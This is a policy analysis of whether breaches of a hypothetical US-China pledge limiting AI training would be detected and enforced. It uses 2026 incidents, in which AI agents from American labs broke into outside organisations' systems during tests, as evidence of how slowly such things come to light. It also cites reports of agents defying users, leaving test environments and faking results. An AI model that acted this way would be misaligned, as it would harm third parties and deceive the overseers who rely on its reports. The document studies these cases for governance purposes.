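# Transparency and Enforceability in US and Chinese Governance of AI Labs

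## What a restraint pledge asks, and the two ways it can be broken

A restraint pledge is a government's promise to a rival that AI development under its jurisdiction will stay within a stated limit. Such a promise would matter most between the United States and China, whose companies and institutes train most of the world's leading AI models. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026 and discussed AI each time. They set up talks on AI's risks and a channel for warning each other of accidents, but reports up to the end of November show no promise from either side to hold development back. The value of such a promise would depend largely on whether the other side would find out about cheating and whether each government can make its own labs comply.

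A breach of a restraint pledge seems easier to detect in the United States than in China, but harder to prevent. American labs work under a free press and alongside independent evaluators, so a breach would probably come to light, but the US government has few settled powers to stop one. The Chinese government has strong powers over its labs and could probably hold them to a limit if it wished, but outsiders see little of what those labs do. This central claim combines four claims, two about each country, and any of them could be wrong.

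### What a pledge could limit

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI in San Francisco and DeepSeek in Hangzhou, are companies or institutes that train the most capable AI models. Training means running large amounts of data through a model and adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it performs well. This takes weeks or months on many thousands of specialised chips. Compute means those chips and the hours they run, both during training and when customers use the finished model.

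Models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, so a limit on compute is a rough limit on capability. Governments can also count and withhold chips, because they are physical goods that few firms can make. The US already withholds its best chips from Chinese buyers. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the most advanced chip they could get under licence was Nvidia's second-tier H200, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same week, the Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese firms from renting better American chips in data centres abroad.

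A cap on training size would set a ceiling on the number of arithmetic operations that go into one model. In principle the number is easy to work out:

operations = chips × operations per second per chip × share of capacity in use × seconds of training

A cluster of 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and running at 40 per cent of capacity, does 4 × 10^19 operations a second. It would reach a ceiling of 10^26 operations in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. (These figures are illustrative; a real ceiling might be well above or below 10^26.) A lab could exceed the ceiling without a new building by letting a training run continue into a second month. Negotiators would also have to revise the ceiling from time to time, because better training methods get more capability out of the same number of operations.

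A pause would forbid new training runs above some size for a fixed period. It is simpler to state than a cap, but the two governments would still have to decide whether further training of an existing model counts as a new run.

A ban on unsupervised AI research by AI systems would restrict how labs use models they already have. AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little human help, can write training code and run experiments. The worry is that they could improve their successors faster than people can check the work. A lab would break the ban if no person really reviewed what its agents did, and the evidence of that would be in the lab's internal records. A foreign government would therefore find the ban harder to check than a cap or a pause, and the lab's own government might struggle too.

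Even the vocabulary is unsettled. Before the first AI talks between the two governments under Trump, Paul Triolo, a technology specialist at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told Reuters that he expected the meeting to try to settle basic terms, "like what defines a frontier AI model" (Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*).

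### The diplomatic position at the start of December 2026

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. Later that year Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, which appeared before the autumn 2026 talks had produced anything, called the Lima statement the only concrete understanding on AI that the two governments had reached. The Geneva channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington.

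Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new dialogue on AI. Xiao (2026) remarked in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that, by early September, the two countries had gone more than two years without an official exchange on the subject. American aims at the Beijing summit were modest. Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that Bessent spoke of a protocol of best practices to keep powerful models from non-state actors. Bessent added that the United States had to keep its lead and should not stifle innovation.

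China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September that the first session had taken place within the trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). When Xi's state visit to Washington ended a day or two later, both governments published their commitments on AI. The two texts, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly the same. Both governments announced a dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, a further exchange in November (the White House wrote "by November") and a bilateral communication channel for incidents. The most visible difference is that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", or SI, at Trump's wish. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs.

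To use the incident channel, a government must first hear about incidents from its own labs. Triolo told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that a likely trigger for a warning would be an AI agent that gains unauthorised access to computer systems in either country. In one such break-in, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models penetrated Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a safety exercise. Before either government could warn the other, Triolo said, it would need a domestic system that obliges AI companies to report serious incidents, and the two governments would then have to agree on a threshold.

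On 10 November Bessent described the plan for the dialogue to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He expected the two sides to share how they test advanced models before release and how they keep human judgment in command of the technology. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reported his warning that nobody should have illusions about the differences between the two countries. ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reported that the plan came "without a commitment to slow AI development".

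Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, for about an hour, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific summit that China was hosting. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and to ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which came from the state news agency Xinhua. Bessent was more specific on American television the next day. He said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations.

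This understanding is thin. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* pointed out that it appears in no written statement from the talks. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and they have yet to decide which operations count as major. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) recorded that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" at a press conference on 20 November, then said at the same event that "whoever wins SI wins".

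None of these arrangements limits AI development. A lab in either country could have begun training a model ten times larger the next day without breaking any of them. The dialogue and the incident channel commit the governments only to talk, and an exchange of testing practices might improve how labs check their models. The Shenzhen understanding comes closest to a restraint pledge because it rules out a military use of AI.

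In late November, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the US House, called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Trump, however, had just told the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposed anything that would "control or stifle" the technology. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought September's modest results might already be close to the most that US-China relations would allow. The leaders expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. A restraint pledge remains hypothetical for now, so any judgment of how one would fare has to rest on clear definitions and comparable cases.

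### Transparency and enforceability

Transparency here means the chance that the other side learns of a breach. If Chinese labs broke a cap ten times and Washington learned of three of the breaches, Chinese transparency towards Washington would be about 30 per cent. The other side might learn of a breach from a newspaper story, a satellite photograph, an intercepted call or a careless boast at a conference. Transparency therefore depends partly on who is looking, and a closed country may be more transparent than it wants to be if its rival has excellent spies.

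Discovering a breach after three years, when the forbidden model has long been in use, does little to help the other side. Any estimate of transparency therefore needs a time limit, as in "the chance of discovering a breach within three months."

Voluntary disclosure is narrower than transparency in the sense used here, because labs choose what to put in the safety reports and test results they publish. A lab could publish hundreds of pages a year and still not be transparent, because it left out the one training run that broke the cap. A lab that published nothing would be transparent if its employees would tell a reporter about such a run the same day.

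Verification, as distinct from transparency, means the procedures one party uses to check that the other complies, such as inspecting data centres. Good verification raises transparency, but the press can expose a breach where no inspection regime exists, and inspectors who visit five declared data centres may learn nothing about an undeclared sixth.

Enforceability is the chance that labs comply when their government wants them to. This definition assumes that the leadership sincerely means to keep its promise, and leaves open whether the actual leadership does. A government with complete control over its labs and no intention of keeping its word would therefore score 100 per cent on enforceability, even though its pledge is worthless.

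A lab may comply with a limit because the law requires it, because the lab depends on state contracts or state-allocated chips, or because its managers agree with the limit. A government with ample legal powers can still fail to enforce the limit if it does not know what its labs are doing. Triolo's remark about incident reporting applies here too: a ministry that learns of a training run only after it has finished can punish the lab but not prevent the breach. Enforceability therefore includes what a government knows about its own labs, while transparency is what the rival government knows about them. These can differ, since Beijing could know everything about a lab that is hidden from Washington.

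Transparency and enforceability are distinct, but transparency also makes a government more willing to comply, because leaders have less reason to order a breach if they expect the rival to discover it. Better enforcement gives no such assurance, since leaders can use the same chain of command to order labs to cheat.

### Defection by choice, defection by failure, and open exit

The standard account in political science of how governments break promises to each other is Putnam's *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988), which describes international negotiation as a game on two levels. At Level I, the leaders bargain with each other. At Level II, each of them needs people at home to go along with the result. Putnam called this second step ratification, and used the word for any decision process, formal or informal, that an agreement needs to take effect. A US Senate vote is ratification in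 this sense, and so is the cooperation of trade unions if a government has promised the International Monetary Fund an austerity programme that it cannot carry out without them. Frontier labs would sit at Level II in both countries, because a cap on training works only if the labs observe it.

Putnam distinguished two kinds of breach. Voluntary defection occurs when a government could keep its promise but decides it would gain more by breaking it. Involuntary defection occurs when a government cannot deliver what it promised.

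One of his examples of the involuntary kind comes from the Kennedy Round, the trade negotiations of the 1960s. American negotiators agreed to abolish the "American Selling Price", a customs rule that set the duty on certain imports according to the price of competing American goods instead of the price of the imports themselves. Congress then failed to approve the change. America's partners lost something they had bargained for, even though the American negotiators had not planned to cheat them.

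Fear of such a failure can stop a deal before anyone signs it. Putnam wrote that in the mid-1980s German officials doubted the Reagan administration could get a budget deficit cut through American politics, however sincere the president was, and that this doubt became a key obstacle to economic coordination among the Western powers. Negotiators at the 1978 Bonn summit also worried much more about President Carter's ability to deliver than about his honesty, but they still reached a deal. Carter promised to free domestic oil prices, and Germany and Japan carried out their parts more than six months before he acted. Putnam wrote that the negotiators assumed each leader would keep his promise "so long as what he has promised is clear and within his power". A cap on AI training could fail both conditions if the governments have not agreed what a frontier model is and if a president lacks the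 authority to hold labs to the limit.

Putnam argued that involuntary defection can be a problem outside democracies too. He cited the London Naval Treaty of 1930, when the prevailing interpretation of Japan's constitution gave the military a special role in ratification. Any group whose cooperation a government needs can keep it from honoring a pledge, whether or not anyone votes. In China, such groups could include ministries, provinces, the armed forces and the labs themselves, though how much they could obstruct Beijing is an empirical question.

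A leader may promise something he cannot deliver because he does not know what domestic actors will accept. Putnam remarked in a footnote that negotiators who knew exactly what their constituents would accept would never propose a deal that was bound to fail. *Involuntary Defection in Two-Level Games* (Iida 1996) turned Putnam's two-level game metaphor into a formal model and found that incomplete information about domestic actors' preferences is crucial to explaining failed ratification. In the case of AI, a president who knew that a certain lab would defy a cap could bargain for a looser one or make no promise. The danger comes from what he does not know when he signs, such as whether Congress will pass the necessary law or whether a lab will go to court.

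The American midterm elections of 3 November 2026, in which Democrats won both chambers of Congress, are a small example of this uncertainty. Guo Shan, an economist at the consultancy Hutong Research, said afterwards in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* that Trump's room to deliver "whatever he promised has declined". If the two presidents had signed a cap in September, Beijing would have been relying on a guess about the next Congress.

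The two kinds of defection can be hard to tell apart, and Putnam warned that a government might pass off a voluntary breach as an involuntary one. A US administration that quietly welcomed a lab's breach could blame the courts, and Beijing could blame a rogue company. The rival might see the breach and still not know how to respond, because cheating calls for a different response than a loss of control. The American excuse would probably be more believable, because the limits on a president's power are public knowledge. Beijing has a reputation for control, and the stronger people believe that control to be, the more deliberate any Chinese breach will look.

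A government can also leave an agreement without breaching it, by withdrawing publicly. In such an open exit, the rival learns of the withdrawal at once and no lab has disobeyed anyone, so neither transparency nor enforceability offers protection. A long notice period or serious consequences for leaving helps. The Geneva channel of 2024 ended in a similar way, when a new administration came in and the talks lapsed. A president who thinks the winner of the AI race wins everything would have a reason to leave a pledge as soon as the country's lead looked decisive or in danger.

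### Three invented cases

Suppose that both governments have promised that no lab under their jurisdiction will train a model with more than 10^26 operations.

Suppose an American company exceeds the cap, the White House orders it to stop, and the company's lawyers reply that the order has no basis in law. This is involuntary defection, and enforceability guards against it. Transparency limits the damage from such a breach, though it doesn't prevent it. If employees talk and a newspaper prints the story, Beijing can demand that Washington act. Beijing can also watch whether Washington tries, which is some evidence of whether the breach was really involuntary.

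Voluntary defection would occur if Chinese officials instructed a lab to exceed the cap and tell no one. Even if Beijing could enforce the pledge almost perfectly, that would not protect Washington, because Beijing would have to want the pledge kept. Its control over labs would make matters worse, since it would help officials get the forbidden run done and keep the staff quiet. Washington's only protection would be transparency, which would probably have to come from intelligence work or an inspection regime that both sides had accepted in advance.

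In the last case, an American defence agency sets up a classified project that trains a model far beyond the cap, in a government facility with security-cleared staff. The government has again chosen the breach, so American enforceability, however strong, does not protect Beijing. Beijing needs transparency, but the usual American sources of it work badly here. Independent evaluators have no access, and reporters have few people to call, all of whom risk prison if they talk. Secret programmes do leak, but they may leak less readily than commercial labs.

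American transparency depends on who breaks the pledge, so the contrast between an open America and a closed China is too simple. Transparency may be lowest for a classified project, which is the breach a suspicious rival fears most.

A little arithmetic makes the point more exact. Let *w* be the chance that a government wants to keep its pledge and *E* its enforceability. Let *T*(chosen) be the chance that the rival discovers a breach which the government ordered, and *T*(lab) the chance that it discovers a breach by a disobedient lab. If a government that wants a breach always gets one, then:

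chance of any breach = (1 − *w*) + *w*(1 − *E*)

chance of a hidden breach = (1 − *w*)(1 − *T*(chosen)) + *w*(1 − *E*)(1 − *T*(lab))

The numbers in the table are invented. In it, both governments are equally honest, with *w* at 80 per cent. Enforceability is 70 per cent in the United States and 95 per cent in China. Both kinds of Chinese breach have a 30 per cent chance of discovery.

| | *T*(chosen) | *T*(lab) | Any breach | Hidden breach |
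|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, equally open everywhere | 90% | 90% | 44% | 4.4% |
| United States, with secret state projects | 30% | 90% | 44% | 16.4% |
| China | 30% | 30% | 24% | 16.8% |

The top and bottom rows match the central claim that the United States breaks its pledge more often, while China more often gets away with it. The middle row changes only the chance of discovering a breach that Washington itself ordered, and this nearly eliminates the American advantage in openness. Of the 16.4 points in that row, 14 come from breaches that the US government chose. Beijing would have no good response to those breaches, even with full access to the American press.

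## Whether cheating by an American lab would come to light

Washington has never made a restraint pledge, so no American lab has broken one. The closest thing to evidence on whether cheating would come to light is a series of incidents in 2026 in which AI agents from American companies entered other organisations' computer systems without permission. The public learned of them from a victim, a foreign government, a newspaper and the labs themselves, in most cases after more than three months. A training run that exceeded a cap would probably take longer to come to light, because it might not affect anyone outside the lab.

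### The incidents of 2026

The fastest disclosure came from Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform that OpenAI agents attacked in July. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) dates the start of the attack to 8 July and its peak to 11–13 July. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it had also gone to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI did not know either. Its internal monitoring tool raised an alert on 19 July, staff found evidence against its own agents on 20 July, and the company disclosed this publicly on 21 July.

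OpenAI was much slower to notify the Australian government. On 18 June (19 June in Australia), one of its agents got into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament, reported that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. The company waited until 10 September to email the agency that runs the portal, at an address for tip-offs from the public. It attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

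Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach in New York on 23 September. He said an investigation would also examine why government systems had failed to detect it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The tabled documents also show that the breached agency's security chief wrote on 18 September that he would ask OpenAI to make nothing public without mutual agreement.

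OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic, another San Francisco lab, to begin reviewing its own test records on 23 July. Within a day, Anthropic had identified three organisations whose systems its Claude models had entered, the first in April. It notified them on 27 July, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, and told the public on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Two of the three victims had not noticed anything, according to Chan's *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (2026).

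A lab can miss breaches even when it searches its own records in earnest. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test sessions but overlooked another set, which contained a fourth breach, dating from January. It disclosed that breach on 9 September (The Straits Times, *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*).

Google's Gemini model entered the systems of three companies in May, during a test run by Irregular, a security firm in Tel Aviv. Irregular told Google in late July. Google informed the three companies and federal authorities, but confirmed the breaches publicly only after the Wall Street Journal asked about them in September, according to Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*. It apparently would not have disclosed them publicly otherwise. Google's reason was that the breaches had caused no harm, and it compared them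 to a bug bounty, a scheme in which companies reward outsiders for finding security flaws. Jack Cable, who runs the AI security start-up Corridor, disagreed, telling the Journal that models were "doing actual cyberattacks", according to News' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026).

| Incident | Happened | Became public | Who revealed it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
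| OpenAI agents, Hugging Face | from 8 July | 16 July (attack); 21 July (OpenAI's role) | Hugging Face; OpenAI | 8 days; 13 days |
| OpenAI agent, Medicare portal | 18 June | 23 September | Australia's prime minister | 97 days |
| Anthropic models, three organisations | from April | 30 July | Anthropic | 3 to 4 months |
| Anthropic model, fourth incident | January | 9 September | Anthropic | 7 to 8 months |
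| Google model, three companies | May | 18 September | Wall Street Journal | 3½ to 4½ months |

If the other side needs to learn of a breach within three months, only the Hugging Face attack clearly came to light in time. The Medicare case came to light five days too late. These delays are long compared with a training run. The illustrative cluster that reaches its cap in about 29 days could do more than three times that much training in 97 days.

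The five cases in the table are also partly linked. Hugging Face detected an intruder, OpenAI then identified itself, and OpenAI's statement prompted Anthropic to check its own records. If Hugging Face had been as inattentive as two of Anthropic's three victims, several of these cases might have come out much later. The table also includes only incidents that came to light. METR, a non-profit research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has documented 44 cases of agents that defied users, left test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Nobody knows how many incidents there were in all, so the record shows delays but not what share of incidents are discovered.

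### A breach with no victim

All five rows describe accidents that reached someone else's computers. Continuing a training run past a cap doesn't involve breaking into anyone's systems, so no outside security team would find an intruder in its logs.

Part of the Hugging Face story gives some idea of whether such cheating would come to light. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reported that a team inside OpenAI saw models reaching the open internet from their test environment in late May, and that an alert in June did not stop the evaluation. The public learned of the May activity only in August, from OpenAI, which by then was explaining an attack that outsiders had noticed. It is hard to say when anyone outside would have heard of these signs without the attack. Employees may not have thought them worth taking to a reporter, but they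 might think a broken promise to China was.

The press did force disclosures that labs had decided against. Besides the Google case, Reuters reported in early September that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German-language wiki and other sites. OpenAI had chosen not to reveal this until Reuters did, according to CNA's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*. But evidence of both labs' incidents already existed outside the labs. The wiki's pages were on the internet, and Irregular, three companies and federal officials knew about Google's breaches. A reporter would need a source among the lab's own staff or contractors to learn of an over-cap run.

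Rival labs have a motive to expose a cheat, since honest companies lose customers when a cap binds only them. They hire one another's employees and sometimes use the same contractors. One such contractor, Irregular, was involved in incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. Yet no rival exposed any of the incidents in the table. Irregular told Google and left publication to Google, as most commercial testers can be expected to do.

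Lawsuits can uncover more, because a court can order a company to hand over internal documents. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a copyright case, a federal judge's order of June 2025 described how Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated books in 2021 and 2022. Like a training run, the downloads involved no intruder for anyone to detect. It took three to four years for them to reach a published ruling, which happened because authors had a legal claim to bring. It is not obvious who could sue over a model that was merely too large.

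Mandatory reports would help expose cheating if they covered large training runs. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency office within 15 days. The definition mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risk, so a long training run would not normally count, and the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 came closer by requiring developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations to the Commerce Department, but Trump revoked it in January 2025. Reports of that kind go to the US government, so Beijing would learn of them only if Washington passed them on or somebody leaked them.

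Voluntary reporting has similar gaps. On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, along with six examples. The examples did not include the Medicare breach, though the company had known about it for five weeks. According to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, cases affecting third parties go on a "Slow Track" for security reasons.

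### What outside evaluators can find

The Hugging Face attack led to the most thorough outside inquiry so far into what happened inside an American lab. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days on OpenAI's premises and took no payment. They received about 1,300 records of what the agents had done, with the agents' written reasoning, and spoke to nine OpenAI researchers.

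This was far more access than outsiders usually get, but OpenAI chose the period, from 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with the investigators on seven questions. According to METR (2026), those questions did not cover whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, how far the security compromise went, or how good OpenAI's own investigation was. The investigators could not run the main model involved and had to take OpenAI's word that the records were unredacted, though they saw no sign of tampering by the company.

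OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, and it cited intellectual property to withhold some context about how it had trained and used the main model. This made the attack slightly harder to understand, but similar omissions would seriously hinder checks on a training cap, because the other side wants to know how much training a model received.

Evaluators who come at a lab's invitation can establish the facts of a known breach, but they are much less likely to discover one the lab is hiding, because the lab can decline to invite them or invite them to look at something else. The inquiry described in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* began after Hugging Face and OpenAI had both gone public. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy argued that nobody should call the report independent, since METR's access to future incidents depends on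 OpenAI's goodwill. That criticism goes a little far, because OpenAI invited the investigators back twice when the first data proved inadequate, and they stated that it had made no cuts important to their conclusions beyond those the report discloses.

Anthropic gave METR wider terms in September. The engagement initially runs for eight weeks, covers records from outside the period of the incidents, and allows employees to share confidential information. METR wants more access, including the ability to run the models involved and analyse training data. With that access, evaluators might well notice that a model had received too much training, provided the lab had told them the model existed.

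### What the law lets employees tell

The likeliest source for an over-cap run is someone who worked on it. Suppose that *n* people know of the run and that each has the same independent chance *q* of telling a reporter or an official within three months. Then:

chance that at least one person talks = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

If 200 people know and each has a 1 per cent chance of talking, the chance of a leak is 87 per cent. It falls to 18 per cent if only 20 people know, or if all 200 know but each is ten times less likely to talk. The inputs are invented, and the calculation overstates the chance of a leak because it treats each person's decision as independent, when colleagues share the same fears and loyalties. A lab that wanted to hide a run would try to tell fewer people and make each of them more afraid to speak.

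The California act counters the fear by forbidding frontier developers to retaliate against certain employees who report dangers, or to bind them by contracts that prevent such reports. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. But the protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which may exclude engineers who keep the chips running. The employee must also reasonably believe that the lab poses a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk or has broken the act, and exceeding a cap might not meet either condition.

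Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The bill would let employees and contractors who suffer retaliation complain to the Labor Department and later go to court, and it would stop companies from using employment agreements to waive these rights. It protects reports of AI-related violations of federal law and of failures to address substantial dangers. If Congress wrote the cap from a restraint pledge into law, the bill would therefore protect an employee who reported a run that exceeded it. If the cap were only a president's promise to Xi, the employee would have to argue that the run was dangerous in itself.

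Current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made a similar complaint in an open letter in June 2024. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, but many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated.

Confidentiality agreements can restrict what employees disclose where these laws don't protect them. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after the report. Ordinary duties of confidentiality remain, and they cover details such as the architecture and size of a training run. A federal trade secrets law of 2016 gives immunity to people who disclose a secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, solely to report a suspected violation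 of law, but not to people who tell a newspaper. Without Anthropic's promise that its staff could speak freely to METR, many of them could not have done so.

All these protections direct the employee to report to an American office. That helps when a company defies Washington, since officials can then act and reporters may hear of it. It does little for Beijing if Washington ordered the breach, because the employee would be reporting the run to the same government. An employee who went straight to Beijing could be prosecuted for economic espionage.

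### Where outsiders cannot look

Outsiders have few clues about a model that a lab never sells, because customers cannot measure its abilities and evaluators who test products before release have nothing to test. OpenAI wrote in August that a "highly capable, internal-only research model", comparable in scale to its product GPT-5.6 Sol, had been mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. Most people learned of this model because it had attacked another company. The Next Web wrote that Europe's reporting rules may not cover it. That would leave a gap in the law for internal models, and a lab that broke a cap would keep its model internal. The lab could still benefit from the model without selling it, for instance by using it to help build the next one.

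Cheating in a classified project is even harder to expose. Intelligence employees can take complaints to an inspector general and, under a 1998 law, to the congressional intelligence committees, but they have no whistleblower protection if they go to the press. PRISM, a secret programme through which the National Security Agency collected data from American internet companies, began in 2007 and became public almost six years later, in June 2013, after Edward Snowden gave documents to reporters. The United States charged him under the Espionage Act.

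Foreign inspectors could in principle look where reporters cannot, but Congress has been wary of them before. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which the United States ratified in 1997, lets any member request a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member state. The inspected state may shield secrets unrelated to chemical weapons but may not refuse the inspection. Yet Congress's implementing law, the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, lets the president deny any inspection that he determines may threaten national security.

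The act also forbids sending samples collected in the United States to a laboratory abroad for analysis. The site's owner, or whoever is in charge of it, decides whether inspectors or site staff take the sample. Owners may refuse entry for any reason or none, and the government must then seek a warrant. As a condition of ratification, the Senate required a criminal search warrant, based on probable cause, for any challenge inspection without consent.

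In an AI agreement, the equivalent of a chemical sample might be a training log, a reading from a chip or a copy of the model's parameters. Congress would have a stronger reason to keep parameters in the country than it had with chemical samples, because anyone with a copy of the parameters has the model. Under a law like that of 1998, Chinese inspectors could probably examine declared commercial runs, on American soil and with American equipment. A warrant for an undeclared site would require evidence of a crime, but inspectors would need access to the site to find much of that evidence, and exceeding the cap would first have to be made a crime. The president could block inspection of any classified project. The chemical weapons treaty has worked with these restrictions in place, but a government that feared secret American projects would notice that the exception for classified projects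 covers them.

### Whether Beijing would believe a leak

Even when newspapers report a breach by an American lab, Beijing has only an unproven claim. The company might deny it, and Chinese officials might suspect that an intelligence agency planted the story, a competitor exaggerated it, or the reporter misunderstood. On this view, American openness produces many claims but few that a rival could act on.

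The incidents of 2026 suggest that some claims are hard to dismiss. Australia's government confirmed the Medicare vulnerability with its own testers, and the emails are now on record in a foreign parliament. Google and OpenAI admitted things that embarrassed them, and companies seldom make such admissions falsely. Hugging Face and OpenAI at first gave materially different accounts of how the agents got into Hugging Face's systems, as The Record noted, but they agreed on whose agents they were. A sceptic in Beijing could doubt details in all these cases and still accept the main fact.

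A leak about a training run would have less evidence behind it, perhaps only one anonymous employee's word against an official denial. Documents would help. If they gave the number and type of chips and the length of the run, Chinese engineers could estimate the number of operations themselves and compare it with what they know of the lab's data centres. China's intelligence services could also use a newspaper story to decide where to look. They would already have something to build on. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI trade secrets for the benefit of China.

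A report of cheating can also be useful without being certain. Suppose Beijing starts with a 20 per cent suspicion that an American lab is over the cap. It thinks a real breach would produce a credible report within three months 87 per cent of the time, the figure when 200 people know about it. It also thinks a false report would appear 5 per cent of the time if there were no breach. A report should then raise its suspicion to about 81 per cent. If Beijing instead puts the chance of a false report at 20 per cent, the report still raises its suspicion to 52 per cent, which is enough to demand an explanation.

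Silence is harder to interpret, because its strength as evidence depends on how many people would have known about a breach. With the same starting suspicion of 20 per cent, the same 1 per cent chance of each person talking and a 5 per cent chance of false reports, three months without a report should lower Beijing's suspicion to about 3 per cent if it believes that 200 people would have known. If it believes that only 20 would have known, its suspicion should fall only to 18 per cent. A free press can therefore reassure Beijing about a large commercial run, but it does little to rule out a small, secret one.

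## Whether Washington can make its labs comply

If Beijing learned that an American lab had exceeded a cap, it would ask Washington to stop the training run. The president could call the lab's chief executive the same day. But if the company refused to stop, he would need a law authorizing him to order it to, and as of the start of December 2026 no federal law limits the size of the models American companies may train.

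A president's promise to a foreign leader does not fill that gap. In 1952 President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Court held that President George W. Bush could not require Texas to follow a judgment of the International Court of Justice. The Senate had approved the treaties involved, but Congress had never made the obligation part of domestic law. An understanding between Trump and Xi without a treaty would give a court even less to enforce.

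Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* that American labs would more or less keep to an AI agreement while China cheated, because the rule of law backs treaties in the United States. American compliance is plausible for a cap that Congress has written into law, since large companies usually obey clear statutes with serious penalties, but much less plausible for a promise with no statute behind it.

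### What the states require

The binding rules on frontier labs come mainly from the states. California's transparency act, SB 53, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

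SB 53 could therefore give a lab's own promise some legal force. If a lab wrote into its framework that it would train nothing above a certain size, California could fine it for breaking that promise. But the lab could change the framework, as long as it published the new version and a justification within 30 days. The fine is also small. If each chip costs $2 an hour to rent (an assumed price), the illustrative cluster of 100,000 chips costs $200,000 an hour, so the maximum fine for one violation equals the cost of five hours of training.

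New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, places similar duties on large developers. It gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Two other Californian bills, as introduced in 2025, dealt with outside checks. SB 813 offered labs some protection from lawsuits if a state-approved private body certified their models, and AB 1405 required AI auditors to enrol with the state.

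None of these measures caps the size of a training run. Even if one did, a president could not use it to enforce a pledge, because the state attorneys general who enforce these measures do not answer to him.

The Trump administration has tried to get rid of state AI laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 stays in force unless a court or Congress overrides it.

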